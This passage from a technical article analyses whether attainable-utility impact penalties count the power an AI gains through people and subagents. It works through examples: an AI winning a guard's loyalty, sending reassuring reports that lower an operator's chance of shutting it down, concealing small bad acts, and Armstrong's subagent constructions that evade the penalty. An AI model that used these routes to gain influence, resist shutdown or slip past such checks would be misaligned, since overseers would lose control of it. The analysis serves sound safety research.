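# Whether attainable-utility penalties already count the power an AI exercises through other agents

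## What an attainable-utility penalty measures

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting the side effects of an artificial agent. The agent earns reward for its assigned task but loses some of it whenever an action changes how well it could pursue other goals. Alexander Turner proposed the method in 2018, and most later versions start from the formulation in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019).

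AUP is meant to limit the harm when designers leave something out of a reward. A designer who rewards a factory robot for crossing the floor will usually forget to mention the paint, vases and expensive equipment along the way. The designer can correct the reward afterwards, but the robot may already have broken the equipment. If the robot stays about as able to do everything else as it was before, it can probably still do what the designer really wanted, and the designer can still redirect it.

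The definition of AUP refers to only one agent, but a capable AI would do much of its work through people and other machines. Whether the penalty counts the AI's influence through them depends on the details of the calculation.

### States, actions and Q-values

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, usually describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state s and the agent picks an action a. Transition probabilities, which depend only on s and a, give the chance of each possible next state. A reward function R assigns a number to taking an action in a state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 arriving after t steps is worth γ^t now.

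The value of a state for a goal R is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts there and acts as well as possible for R from then on. This is the goal's attainable utility. A Q-value is the same thing with the first move fixed. The agent takes action a now, whether or not a is a good idea, and acts optimally for R afterwards:

Q_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q_R(s′,a′) ]

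Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the agent's own next actions.

For example, a goal might give a warehouse robot a reward of 1 for every time step it begins inside a charging bay, with γ = 0.9. A robot already in the bay can collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the robot is one step outside, the Q-value is 9 for entering at once, 8.1 for waiting a step before entering, 7.29 for stepping in the wrong direction, and 0 for permanently jamming the door. These Q-values measure how much reward the robot could get if it pursued the goal after each action, even if it never actually goes near the bay.

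### The penalty

The designer gives the agent a primary reward, which is the reward for the task, and a set of auxiliary rewards, which serve only to measure the agent's ability. There is also a no-op, the action of doing nothing for one step, written ∅. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

PENALTY(s,a) = Σ over R of |Q_R(s,a) − Q_R(s,∅)|

where the sum runs over the auxiliary rewards. For each of these goals the agent compares how well it could do after acting with how well it could do after idling for one step, drops the sign and adds up the results. With the charging bay as the only auxiliary goal, a step in the wrong direction has a penalty of 0.81, a step into the bay 0.9 and jamming the door 8.1.

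These numbers mean little by themselves, because the units of a reward are arbitrary. If every auxiliary reward doubled, the penalty would double with them. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by a yardstick. The usual one is the agent's total attainable utility after idling:

SCALE(s) = Σ over R of Q_R(s,∅)

The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · PENALTY(s,a) / SCALE(s)

in which R is the primary reward and λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs. In the warehouse the yardstick is 8.1, so the wrong step scores 0.1 and the jammed door scores 1. At λ = 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, jamming the door costs 0.67 of reward. A task worth 1 would still pay for it if there were no other way to finish. The penalty is a price, which has the advantage that an agent can still break eggs when somebody has asked for an omelette.

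The choice of SCALE has some odd consequences. In the small test worlds of 2019, reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could earn no auxiliary reward. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore exactly 1 and the net reward was 1 − λ, so with λ above 1 the agent never finished. Adding a constant to every auxiliary reward also changes the scaled penalty, because the constant cancels in the unscaled penalty but stays in SCALE. Dividing by the penalty of some mild reference action avoids this. Turner's original 2018 proposal used that method, with a device that makes one paperclip as the unit of impact. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) drops SCALE and averages the differences over the auxiliary set.

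The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses so that it discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the agent predicts that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. It can achieve none of its auxiliary goals while off, so hiding somewhere in the factory would raise its Q-values compared with idling. If only losses counted, the agent would not be penalized for hiding. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), a descendant of the method, averages only the negative changes, so an agent under that rule can gain any amount of ability without penalty.

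The auxiliary goals can be nearly meaningless. The 2019 experiments drew them at random, and the designer need not include the correct goal among them. This relies on an agent's abilities to achieve different goals rising and falling together. A robot gets worse at nearly everything if it breaks itself and better at nearly everything if it finds a master key, so either event changes its ability to achieve even a random goal. Turner had only this informal argument at the time and worked on the theory later.

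### What the comparison is with

Every penalty of this kind compares the result of an action with a baseline situation. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) separated the choice of baseline from the choice of what to measure, and described three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began work. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now had the agent done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be had the agent acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing on that step. The paper defines doing nothing (the no-op) as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

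AUP uses the stepwise baseline, which is why the formula contains Q_R(s,∅). Here s is the agent's current state, including the effects of its earlier actions. Under this baseline, doing nothing never incurs a penalty, and each action incurs its penalty once. The other two baselines have known faults. The first, for example, can reward an agent for preventing changes that other people are making.

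In the idle branch, the agent does nothing for only one step, and the Q-value then assumes that it pursues the auxiliary goal as well as possible. Because some effects take several steps to unfold, the planning agents in the 2019 work compare two longer stretches, one in which the agent acts once and then idles, and one in which it idles throughout. The comparison is still between what the agent could achieve from the end of each stretch onward.

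### The dilemma behind the method

Before AUP, penalties for side effects mostly measured changes in the world, by counting altered objects, variables with new values, or states the agent could no longer reach. Turner had designed one called whitelisting, which penalized any change to an object that was not on an approved list. In mid-2018, Turner described a problem that seemed to affect all such penalties whenever anyone else was present.

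If the penalty covers everything that would not have happened had the AI done nothing, it also covers people's responses to what the AI does. The AI then has a reason to keep people from responding, and in an extreme case it would try to hold everyone around it still. Turner called this clinginess.

The alternative is to model people as agents who make their own decisions, and to leave the effects of those decisions out of the penalty. If the AI pushes a vase to the left and a person then decides to smash it, the AI is penalized only for the push. But this allows scapegoating, in which an AI whose task goes better with the vase broken persuades or threatens somebody else into smashing it and avoids the penalty for the damage. Turner saw no way to write a formula that distinguishes smashing a vase at gunpoint from smashing one on a whim without building in a judgement about which kinds of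 influence are acceptable. Much of the appeal of impact penalties had been that they avoided such judgements.

Turner's essay *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which introduced AUP later that year, restates the dilemma and traces it to the idea of "effects on the world". If the penalty isn't based on a list of effects, nobody has to decide whose effects they are. The agent considers only whether the action leaves it more or less able to achieve things.

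The argument that AUP avoids clinginess is fairly direct. AUP does not penalize the agent for what people do in itself, idling never incurs a penalty, and the comparison starts afresh at every step, so the agent can't reduce its penalty by stopping people from acting. The argument that AUP avoids scapegoating is that it makes no exemption for other people's actions that the agent could exploit. An agent that acquires a powerful assistant can achieve more than before, and its Q-values should rise no matter who carries out the work. Turner wrote that "AUP has no scapegoating incentive" and that creating a high-impact successor is about as impactful as being one. The essay does not derive either claim from the formula. Both require that the assistant's or successor's abilities affect the Q-values computed for the original agent, and that this effect differ between acting and idling.

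In a 2021 interview on AXRP, his podcast about AI safety research, Daniel Filan asked Turner why the penalty measures the machine's ability when the worry is about ours. Filan argued that a broken vase is bad because its owner can no longer put it on the table, and that what the robot might have done with it hardly matters. Turner agreed that the choice was largely one of convenience, because the designer knows which actions a robot can take, while a person's possible actions are very hard to write down. There is also a substantive reason for the choice, which is that as long as people can correct the robot and it can still do what they would ask, its ability limits how far their prospects can fall. Turner conceded that the robot's abilities and people's abilities can differ, since a robot might be able to consume more coffee per minute than its owner. The argument also assumes that the robot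 accepts correction, which a sufficiently capable AUP agent might not do.

### Ability as power

The 2018 essay already equated this kind of ability with power, quoting a definition of power as a position from which arbitrary goals are easier to reach. Turner liked to point out that the French and Spanish words for power, *pouvoir* and *poder*, are also the verbs for being able to. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, connect the idea with a view in philosophy on which power is a disposition, the ability to achieve a range of goals, and give it a formula:

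POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[ V_R(s) − R(s) ]

V_R(s) is the attainable utility of goal R in state s, and E_R averages over goals drawn from some distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent did not choose its starting state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can also move to a second state and stay in whichever has the higher reward has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. POWER depends heavily on the distribution of goals. For example, if the distribution contains only the goal of being switched off, the switched-off state has the highest POWER.

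AUP's penalty is closely related to POWER, but POWER averages over goals, while the penalty adds up the absolute change for each goal. An action that brings one charging bay nearer and moves another equally far away may leave the average unchanged, but the agent is still penalized for both changes. However, an agent cannot raise its total ability over the auxiliary goals, compared with idling, without a penalty at least as large as the rise, because a sum of absolute changes is never smaller than the absolute change in the sum. This is the best formal reason to treat AUP as a limit on gaining power, but it holds only for ability that the Q-values contain. Turner (2022) states in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that collects this work, that the thesis offers no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

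Later work still focuses on a single agent. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five utilities in strict order for an AI that should accept correction. A version of the AUP penalty, computed over the AI's beliefs, ranks just above the task. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about neural networks that learn to care for someone, describes the futures AUP protects as "the agent's own options".

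Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise baseline in 2019 partly to allow for the responses of humans and other agents "implicitly present in the environment", but in 2020 Turner and colleagues stated that their method neither assumes nor models another agent. Their standard example of power is money, which is useful for many goals only because other people will exchange goods and labour for it. So at least some of what others would do for an agent seems to belong in its attainable utility, even though the formula has no symbol for them.

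The maximum in Q_R(s,a) runs over one agent's actions. Does Q_R(s,a) include what other people and machines would do for that agent? If so, does it differ from Q_R(s,∅) when the agent gains their help or uses it?

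## How other people's responses enter the calculation

An AI's attainable utility includes what other people would do for it. The calculation treats people as part of the environment, so if they answer requests, the AI can get things done by asking. But the penalty depends on whether acting would leave the AI with a different amount of influence than idling would, so the result differs between having influence, gaining more of it and using it.

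### From a person's habits to transition probabilities

Take a world that contains an AI and one other person. The next state depends on what both of them do. Let a be the AI's action, h the person's action, and P(s′|s,a,h) the chance that the two together lead from state s to state s′. Let π(h|s,a) be the chance that the person responds to a by doing h. The chance that the AI ends up in s′ after doing a is then

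P(s′|s,a) = Σ over h of π(h|s,a) · P(s′|s,a,h)

The left-hand side is an ordinary transition probability, as a Markov decision process requires. The person no longer appears in the notation, but the probability still depends on their habits. If a reward depends on what the person does, its expected value uses the same average over their actions.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves that this replacement is exact for any number of other agents, as long as each follows a fixed policy, meaning a fixed rule that sets the probability of each action in each state. The remaining agent then faces a true Markov decision process, and its optimal policy is its best response to the others. In that proof all the agents move at once, so a request becomes part of the next state and the answer comes one step later. In the worked examples of *Towards a New Impact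 Measure*, the human and the AI take turns, as in the formula above.

Putting the average into the Q-value gives

Q_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · Σ over h of π(h|s,a) · Σ over s′ of P(s′|s,a,h) · max over a′ of Q_R(s′,a′)

The formula averages over what the person might do and maximises over what the AI might do. Although the AI can't choose the person's action, it can choose what to say, offer or threaten, and each option has its own probability of getting the person to do something useful. If the quickest way to get a parcel is to ask somebody to fetch it, the optimal policy for that goal has the AI ask. The policy would likewise have the AI give orders, pay or argue if that were quickest. An AI that can only produce text can move a parcel only by getting people to act, so its attainable utility for that goal comes entirely from what they would do in response.

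Researchers who train AIs to work with people already calculate in this way. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) describe it for a cooking game in which two players make soup together. If the designers know how the human player behaves, they can embed that behaviour in the environment and train the AI as though it were alone. The AI's best play then depends heavily on its partner. If the partner stands still, for example, the AI should take over the partner's jobs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the same average but lets the other agents' actions depend on the whole history of the interaction. The one alternative it gives is to model each of the other agents explicitly.

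Real people remember how others have treated them. Garrido-Merchán's result allows for this if their memory becomes part of the state. A guard's trust in the AI is then a fact about the world, like the position of a crate, and the AI can change it. If the AI can't observe the trust, it has to plan with its beliefs about it. The result fails when people's policies change in ways that the state leaves out, which happens whenever several agents are learning at the same time. (An AI can also be mistaken about people, which is a problem for its world model.)

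Turner told AXRP that the world may respond to an AI's action "via agents in the world or just mechanistically", and that the stepwise comparison does not distinguish between the two. In the formula, a guard who opens a door for three requests in ten counts the same as a faulty latch that gives way to three pushes in ten.

The formula doesn't distinguish between kinds of influence. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) identifies three kinds that one AI agent can have on another: persuasion, through information, arguments or framing; deception, through falsehoods; and coercion, through threats and costs. All three act on the target's decision, so they enter the calculation as changes in π(h|s,a). If a threat and a good argument would each make somebody 80% likely to comply, and nothing else differs, they have the same Q-value and the same penalty. The designer therefore doesn't have to judge which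 influence is acceptable, a problem that troubled Turner in 2018, but the penalty also gives the AI no reason to prefer the argument to the threat.

### Full and partial control

Suppose the other agent always does as it is told. For each action it could take, there is an order that produces it with certainty, so the average over h reduces to one term, the action the AI ordered. Choosing the best order is then the same as choosing the best of the other agent's actions. The maximum formally covers only the AI's own actions, but in effect it covers the other agent's as well.

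Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who has argued that subagents can defeat attainable-utility penalties, concedes that the penalty indirectly includes a subagent if the AI has total control over it, because the subagent's actions are then really the AI's own and show up in its attainable utility. Armstrong's example is a grid with a red button, where the auxiliary reward is 1 the first time any robot stands on the button. The first robot is eight moves away, so its attainable utility is γ^8, or 0.43 at γ = 0.9. A second robot stands next to the button. If the second robot will move onto the button when the first one shouts, the first robot's attainable utility is γ, or 0.9, even though the first robot hasn't moved.

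Command over others can also replace an ability that the AI has lost. In another of Armstrong's cases, the first robot gives its only pair of legs to the second. The first robot can no longer reach the button itself, but if the second obeys and can get there just as quickly, the first robot's attainable utility does not change. In that case, the penalty is the same whether the first robot can walk to the button or has to send the second.

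Most influence is only partial. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) represents the degree of influence by a compliance rate ε. With probability ε the person does what the AI's message directs, and otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. At ε = 0 the AI's messages have no effect, and at ε = 1 the person always follows them, so the AI acts directly through the person.

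Oberman proves that raising ε never shrinks the set of futures that the AI can bring about. An AI with more influence can reproduce anything it could have done with less, because it can sometimes tell the person to do what they were already going to do. Oberman measures an AI's power by how far it could push events from the person's default course, but the result holds for any measure that never falls when more futures become available. Attainable utility is such a measure, since adding futures to a set can't make the best one worse. So, for a given state of the world, more compliance never lowers the attainable utility of any auxiliary goal.

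The proof requires that the AI can send messages recommending anything the person could do unprompted. This is realistic for a language model, but it can fail for a simpler machine. For example, a worker who used to solve problems alone may become less useful to the machine if they now wait for instructions it cannot give.

### A guard and a door

In a small example, a guard controls door D, which the AI can't open. The auxiliary reward is 1 on the step when D opens, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the AI asks, the guard opens the door with probability 0.3. The guard's first answer is final.

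If the AI idles now and then pursues the auxiliary goal as well as it can, it will ask on the next step:

Q_D(s,∅) = 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

If the guard ignored the AI completely, this would be 0, so the whole 0.27 comes from influence over him.

Now suppose that the guard is about to lose a day's pay because of a clerical error. The AI can correct the record on this step and at no other time. He would be grateful, and the chance that he opens the door on request would rise to 0.8. The Q-value of correcting the record is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the penalty is

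|0.72 − 0.27| = 0.45

The AI incurs this penalty even if the door is irrelevant to its goal. In this case AUP seems to do what Turner hoped, without needing a definition of a helper.

How much this matters to the AI depends on the other auxiliary goals. With D as the only one, SCALE is 0.27 and the scaled penalty is 1.67. At the default λ of 0.67, correcting the record reduces the AI's reward by 1.12, which outweighs a task worth 1. If the auxiliary set also contains the charging bay from earlier, with a Q-value of 8.1 that has nothing to do with the guard, the reduction falls to 0.04. A guard who matters for only one of many goals therefore adds little to the penalty. If he holds the keys to the whole building, his loyalty affects most of the goals, and the penalty stays large.

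The penalty also depends on what the 0.3 represents. Treating the guard's answer as final makes sense if he has already decided and the AI doesn't know which way. If he decided afresh each time, the AI could keep asking until he gave in, which would already give it most of what his loyalty could add. The no-op value would then be 0.73 and the value after winning his gratitude 0.88, so the penalty would fall from 0.45 to 0.15.

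The result depends most on the assumption that the AI can correct the record only now. If the opportunity stayed open, an AI that idled on this step could correct the record on the next step and ask on the one after. The no-op value would then be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, and the penalty for winning the guard over at once would be only 0.072. With the discount factor from the 2019 experiments, γ = 0.996, the penalty would be 0.003.

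Turner and colleagues noticed the same weakness in a different case. An AI will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch immediately incurs a penalty of only 1, because an AI that idled first could still disable it on the second step. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. The planning agents in that paper compare longer stretches, which solves the problem for the off-switch because the chance to disable it runs out while the AI is idling. Comparing longer stretches doesn't help with a guard whom the AI could win over on any day of the year. At the end of both stretches the AI can still win him over, and the comparison is between 0.8 and 0.72.

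This result is somewhat reasonable, because an AI that can win the guard's loyalty whenever it likes already has most of the power that his loyalty would bring. But it also means that the penalty for winning people over is smallest for the AI that can do so most easily.

### Having influence, gaining it and using it

The penalty depends on which response the AI brings about in the guard. The table gives the unscaled penalty under the usual rule, which counts changes in both directions, and under two variants, one that counts only increases and one that counts only decreases. As before, the AI can win the guard's gratitude only on this step.

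| What the AI does | Guard's later compliance | Q-value for D | Penalty, both directions | Increases only | Decreases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrects the pay record | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Asks for a favour he doesn't mind | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks for a favour he resents | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

The AI incurs no penalty for influence it already has, however large, because that influence is in both Q-values and cancels out. If a company put an AI in charge of a thousand obedient machines, the machines would add nothing to the penalty as long as the AI's actions left its command over them unchanged.

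The influence an AI already has can reduce the penalty for gaining more. When compliance rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the Q-value for D rises by 0.09, and dividing by a SCALE of 0.27 gives 0.33. When compliance rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the Q-value also rises by 0.09, but SCALE is now 0.72, so the result is 0.125. The 2020 version of AUP doesn't have this problem because it drops SCALE.

What cancels is strictly the influence that would survive a step of idling, and some influence fades. In Oberman's model the compliance rate changes according to

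ε_{t+1} = (1 − δ)·ε_t + η·(1 − ε_t)

where δ is the rate at which people drift back to their own habits and η is how strongly the AI's latest message builds reliance. With no fading, a single message with η = 5/7 takes compliance from 0.3 to 0.8, as correcting the pay record did. If δ is 0.1, a compliance rate of 0.8 slips to 0.72 while the AI idles. A message just strong enough to hold it at 0.8 raises the Q-value for D from 0.648 to 0.72, and the AI incurs a penalty of 0.072 for keeping what it had.

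AUP handles gains in influence best, and here it has an advantage over penalties based on changes in the world. Oberman points out that a message can build reliance even when it tells the person to do exactly what they were going to do anyway. In one of the paper's examples, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't find the way alone. A check on whether each message changed the driver's behaviour could miss this. An attainable-utility comparison can detect it because it measures what the AI could get the driver to do next. The penalty for each message will still be small if the AI could equally well build the same reliance later.

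The penalty is largest for influence over whoever can switch the AI off. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 for every step the AI begins switched on, the discount factor is 0.9, and an operator will decide once, at the end of this step, whether to shut the AI down permanently. If the AI idles, the chance of shutdown is 0.5 and the Q-value is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. If it instead sends a reassuring report that cuts the chance to 0.1, the Q-value rises to 9.1, for a penalty of 3.6. Nearly every auxiliary goal depends on the AI running, so changing the chance of shutdown moves nearly all the Q-values in the same direction, and adding more goals does little to dilute the penalty.

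The AI is also penalized when its Q-values fall, as they do if it makes an otherwise satisfied operator much more likely to shut it down. Turner described this in 2018 as an incentive to seek approval, and told AXRP of a hope that the penalty would reflect people's reactions to conduct they disliked. But this part of the penalty depends on the operator's reaction. If the operator never finds out, the chance of shutdown stays the same and this part is zero. *Towards a New Impact Measure* acknowledges this, predicting that an AI would do small bad things only when practically sure that nobody would notice, and lists concealment among the ways to game the penalty.

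Using influence usually incurs no penalty. Suppose the AI asks the guard to leave a side gate unlocked, and he is just as willing to open D afterwards. The Q-value for D is 0.27 whether or not the AI asks, and the penalty is zero. The unlocked gate may matter a great deal to the people who work in the building, but it affects the penalty only if it makes the AI better or worse at one of its auxiliary goals. Similarly, if the AI asks the guard to report a colleague and she loses her job, the AI incurs no penalty unless her absence makes it better or worse at an auxiliary goal.

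Even asking for D itself incurs a penalty of only 0.03, because the AI's expected reward is 0.3 if it asks now and 0.27 if it idles and asks on the next step.

Some requests use up influence. If the guard resents leaving the gate unlocked, and the probability that he would open D drops to 0.1, the Q-value falls to 0.09. Under the usual rule, the AI incurs a penalty of 0.18. A rule that counts only increases would not penalise the AI for exhausting his goodwill, and a rule that counts only decreases would not penalise it for winning his loyalty. Spending money can also reduce influence. If the guard would open D with probability 0.8 for a coin and 0.3 without one, and the AI spends its only coin on having him move a crate, its Q-value for D drops from 0.72 to 0.27. The penalty is 0.45, the same as for winning his loyalty. An AI that pays for favours can therefore incur penalties that an AI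 ordering the same favours does not.

A helper's time is also limited. If the side gate keeps the guard away from D for one extra step, the Q-value for D falls from 0.27 to 0.243. This loss is small, and it almost disappears when γ is close to 1.

The AI can also avoid the penalty for lost goodwill by combining actions. The formula compares the net result of one action with the result of idling, so a request that would lower the guard's compliance by 0.2, delivered together with flattery that raises it by 0.2, leaves the Q-value for D unchanged. If each were available only on this step, either one alone would incur a penalty of 0.18, but together they incur none. The usual rule therefore gives the AI some reason to keep the guard's goodwill while using him, which might be worse from his point of view than open exploitation.

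AUP also treats general and specific influence differently. The pay record made the guard readier to do whatever the AI asked, including opening D, which raised the Q-value. If he instead agrees to do one particular thing for the AI's task, and is no readier to do anything else, the Q-value for D stays at 0.27. The penalty therefore counts the guard's cooperation only to the extent that it would carry over to the auxiliary goals. Trust usually does carry over, just as a robot's abilities tend to rise and fall together, and this counts in AUP's favour. But an AI that wanted to avoid the penalty would look for agreements that covered only its own task.

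The AI incurs the penalty when it gains the influence and little or nothing when it uses it, so a long enough task can make the gain worthwhile. In the guard example, with D as the only auxiliary goal, winning his loyalty incurs a penalty of 1.12 after scaling. Suppose the guard can also do the AI a favour worth 0.3 of primary reward on every later step, and decides afresh each time whether to do it. Raising his compliance from 0.3 to 0.8 adds an average of 0.15 per step, or 1.35 in total after discounting. That is more than the penalty, so the AI should correct the pay record and then ask for the favour on every later step.

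The same gain would not be worthwhile in a shorter job. Oberman finds a similar threshold in a model with no impact penalty, where an AI earns reward for the user's approval in each round. In one worked example, the optimal AI builds up the user's reliance in conversations of sixteen rounds but never in conversations of fifteen.

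## People and machines that act whatever the AI does next

The guard affected the penalty because he responded to the AI, but many people and machines that further an AI's goal do not respond to it. A contractor may finish the job after the client has stopped answering the phone, and a robot with a fixed program completes its round whether or not anybody is watching. Such helpers can be very useful to an AI, but the penalty leaves out most of what they could do.

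### What happens anyway and what the AI can add

Attainable utility has two parts. Let N_R(s) be the reward that goal R would be expected to yield if the AI did nothing from state s onward. Then

V_R(s) = N_R(s) + [V_R(s) − N_R(s)]

N_R(s) is the value obtained if the AI does nothing further, and the bracket is the most that the AI's later choices could add to it. The bracket is never negative because doing nothing is one of those choices.

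All of an obedient person's abilities count, because the AI can order that person to use any of them. If the person is independent, the chance of each thing he might do stays the same whatever the AI does next. His plans can still affect the Q-value by changing what happens anyway, but actions he won't take have zero weight in the Q-value, however easily he could take them.

Under two conditions the parts can even be computed separately, as Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, prove. One condition is that some part of the state, x, changes by its own rules, which no action affects. The other is that the reward is a sum of two terms, one of which depends on x alone. With e for the rest of the state,

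V(e,x) = V_exo(x) + V_end(e,x)

and only V_end contains a maximum over the agent's actions. In their example, a controller manages a mobile phone network whose customers come and go as they please. The controller can ignore V_exo when it looks for the best policy, and it often learns faster if it does. A designer of impact penalties can't ignore V_exo so easily, because the AI's present action may be what set the helper going.

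A goal that gives reward only the first time a door opens violates the second condition, because the AI can add nothing once the helper has opened it. The split between N_R and the bracket still holds for this goal, but what the AI can add depends on the helper's plans.

Political theorists draw a similar distinction. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses Brian Barry's account, in which luck is how likely you are to get what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying adds to that likelihood. For a goal worth 1, and without discounting, attainable utility is luck plus decisiveness, a sum Barry wouldn't call power. If Mexico's interests match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

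Keith Dowding extended the idea to "systematic luck", the luck of groups that regularly get what they want because of the way society is organised. Lukes and Haglund object that such luck usually has a history, and that earlier uses of power often produced what looks arbitrary if one considers only the present. The objection applies well to an AI that recruits a helper. From the next step on, the helper's plans are part of the world, so under the stepwise baseline they are in both Q-values. The penalty can count them only on the step when the AI brings them about, and only if they change the value of an auxiliary goal.

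### A guard with a master key

Now suppose the AI runs the building's key cabinet and, on this step only, can give the guard a master key that opens every door. As before, the auxiliary reward is 1 when door D opens, and if the AI asked the guard to open D, he would do so with probability 0.3.

In one version, the guard has decided to open door D himself. Once he has the key, he will open it on the next step with probability 0.8, whatever the AI does. In another, he will use the key only on door E, which the AI needs open for its task, and will treat requests about D as he always has.

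| The AI's action and the guard's later conduct | Happens anyway | AI can add | Value for D | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idles; he opens D if asked, with probability 0.3 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Corrects his pay record; he opens D if asked, with probability 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Releases the key; he opens D with probability 0.8 regardless | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Releases the key; he opens E, and still opens D if asked, with probability 0.3 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
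| Releases the key; he opens E and ignores all requests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

AUP does count some help that comes whatever the AI does next. The penalty for D is 0.45 whether the guard opens it out of gratitude or on his own initiative. In the second case the AI has lost all its influence over D, but its attainable utility for D has still risen, because D is now more likely to open than the AI could have made it.

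If he opens only E, the value for D does not change. He could now open any door in the building, but he won't, and the AI can't make him. The AI has gained the one thing it wanted from him without a penalty. In the last row, the AI is penalized for losing its 0.3 chance with D. This is not a real safeguard, because the penalty would be the same if the AI had offended him and never released a key.

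Adding E to the auxiliary set changes the result. If he is certain to open it on the next step, and nobody would have opened it otherwise, E's value rises from 0 to 0.9. With D and E as the only auxiliary goals, releasing the key reduces the AI's reward by 2.23 at the default λ, more than a task worth 1 could make up for. But the designer would have to know that E mattered, and AUP was supposed to work without that kind of knowledge.

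Random auxiliary goals help a little. If a goal assigns a random number to every complete state of the building, states with E open get different numbers from states with E shut, so opening E shifts the value of almost every goal. The shift is small when the AI has plenty of other options. Suppose the numbers lie between 0 and 1, and the AI can settle in any of 100 states while E is shut or any of 100 others once it is open. For each goal, the shift is the difference between the best of 100 random numbers and the best of another 100, which is about 0.01 on average. With only one state on each side, the average difference would be a third. The more abilities an AI has of its own, therefore, the smaller the penalty it incurs for what an independent helper does.

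### The corridor world

Armstrong designed the grid with the red button to show how an AI could exploit this. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), a robot moves one square per turn and earns a primary reward of 1 the first time any robot reaches a blue button in the east. The red button, 8 moves from the start, is the only auxiliary goal. The parts of a second robot lie beside the first robot, which can assemble and program it.

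Here Armstrong uses the inaction baseline and counts only increases. Had the first robot done nothing since the start, its attainable utility would still be 0.43 (γ^8 at γ = 0.9), so the penalty in any state s is

max(0, V_red(s) − 0.43)

The robot incurs no penalty as long as it stays at least 8 moves from the red button. The short corridor to the blue button runs right past the red one. One move from the red button, the robot's attainable utility would be 0.9 and the penalty for that step 0.47. A longer corridor stays far enough from the red button to avoid the penalty, but takes 28 turns. A one-way door in front of the blue button prevents the robot from turning back towards the red one at the end. If the penalty's weight is large enough, the robot takes the long corridor and earns γ^28, or 0.05.

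The second robot can go down the short corridor and reach the blue button in 9 turns. If assembling the second robot takes n turns, the first robot earns γ^(n+9). When n is less than 19, this is more than the γ^28 it would earn by going the long way round. The reward is 0.28 if assembly takes 3 turns, which is more than five times the reward for the long way round. It falls to 0.14 for 10 turns and 0.06 for 18.

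This requires that the first robot incur no penalty for assembling the second robot or for the second robot's journey. Assembly incurs no penalty if the second robot starts no closer to the red button than the first, because the first robot's quickest way to get the button pressed is still to walk there itself. Armstrong adds that the first robot should write the second robot's program early, make it hard to change and attach the legs last. If the program were still editable when the second robot was nearly finished, the first robot could also use it to reach the red button, which could raise the first robot's attainable utility.

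When the second robot passes directly above the red button, it could step down onto it in one move, so its own attainable utility for that goal would be 0.9. But the penalty uses the first robot's attainable utility. The first robot is still 8 moves away and can do no better than walk there, so its attainable utility is 0.43 and the penalty is zero.

A commenter on Armstrong's earlier essay *Appendix* suggested that when the AI calculates attainable utility, it varies its own goal but takes the subagent as given. The first robot calculates what it would achieve if its goal were to have the red button pressed, but not what the second robot would achieve with that goal. Armstrong accepted this as part of the explanation.

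The first robot may gain from building the second even when it could do the job itself. If Armstrong removes the one-way door, the first robot is within 8 moves of the red button when it reaches the end of the long corridor, and it starts to incur penalties there. It avoids all of them by staying at home and sending the second robot.

*Appendix* describes another world, in which a robot that steps on one of several glowing squares can teleport anywhere from then on. The red button can be reached only by teleporting, so AUP keeps the first robot from getting any closer to a glowing square than it was at the start. It can walk to the blue button only by zigzagging down a long corridor. If it builds a second robot and stays where it is, the second robot can step onto a glowing square and teleport straight to the blue button. The penalty is zero even though the second robot can now go anywhere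 instantly, because the first robot is no closer to teleporting than before. Building the second robot is the better option if walking would take more than three turns longer.

### Robots and boulders

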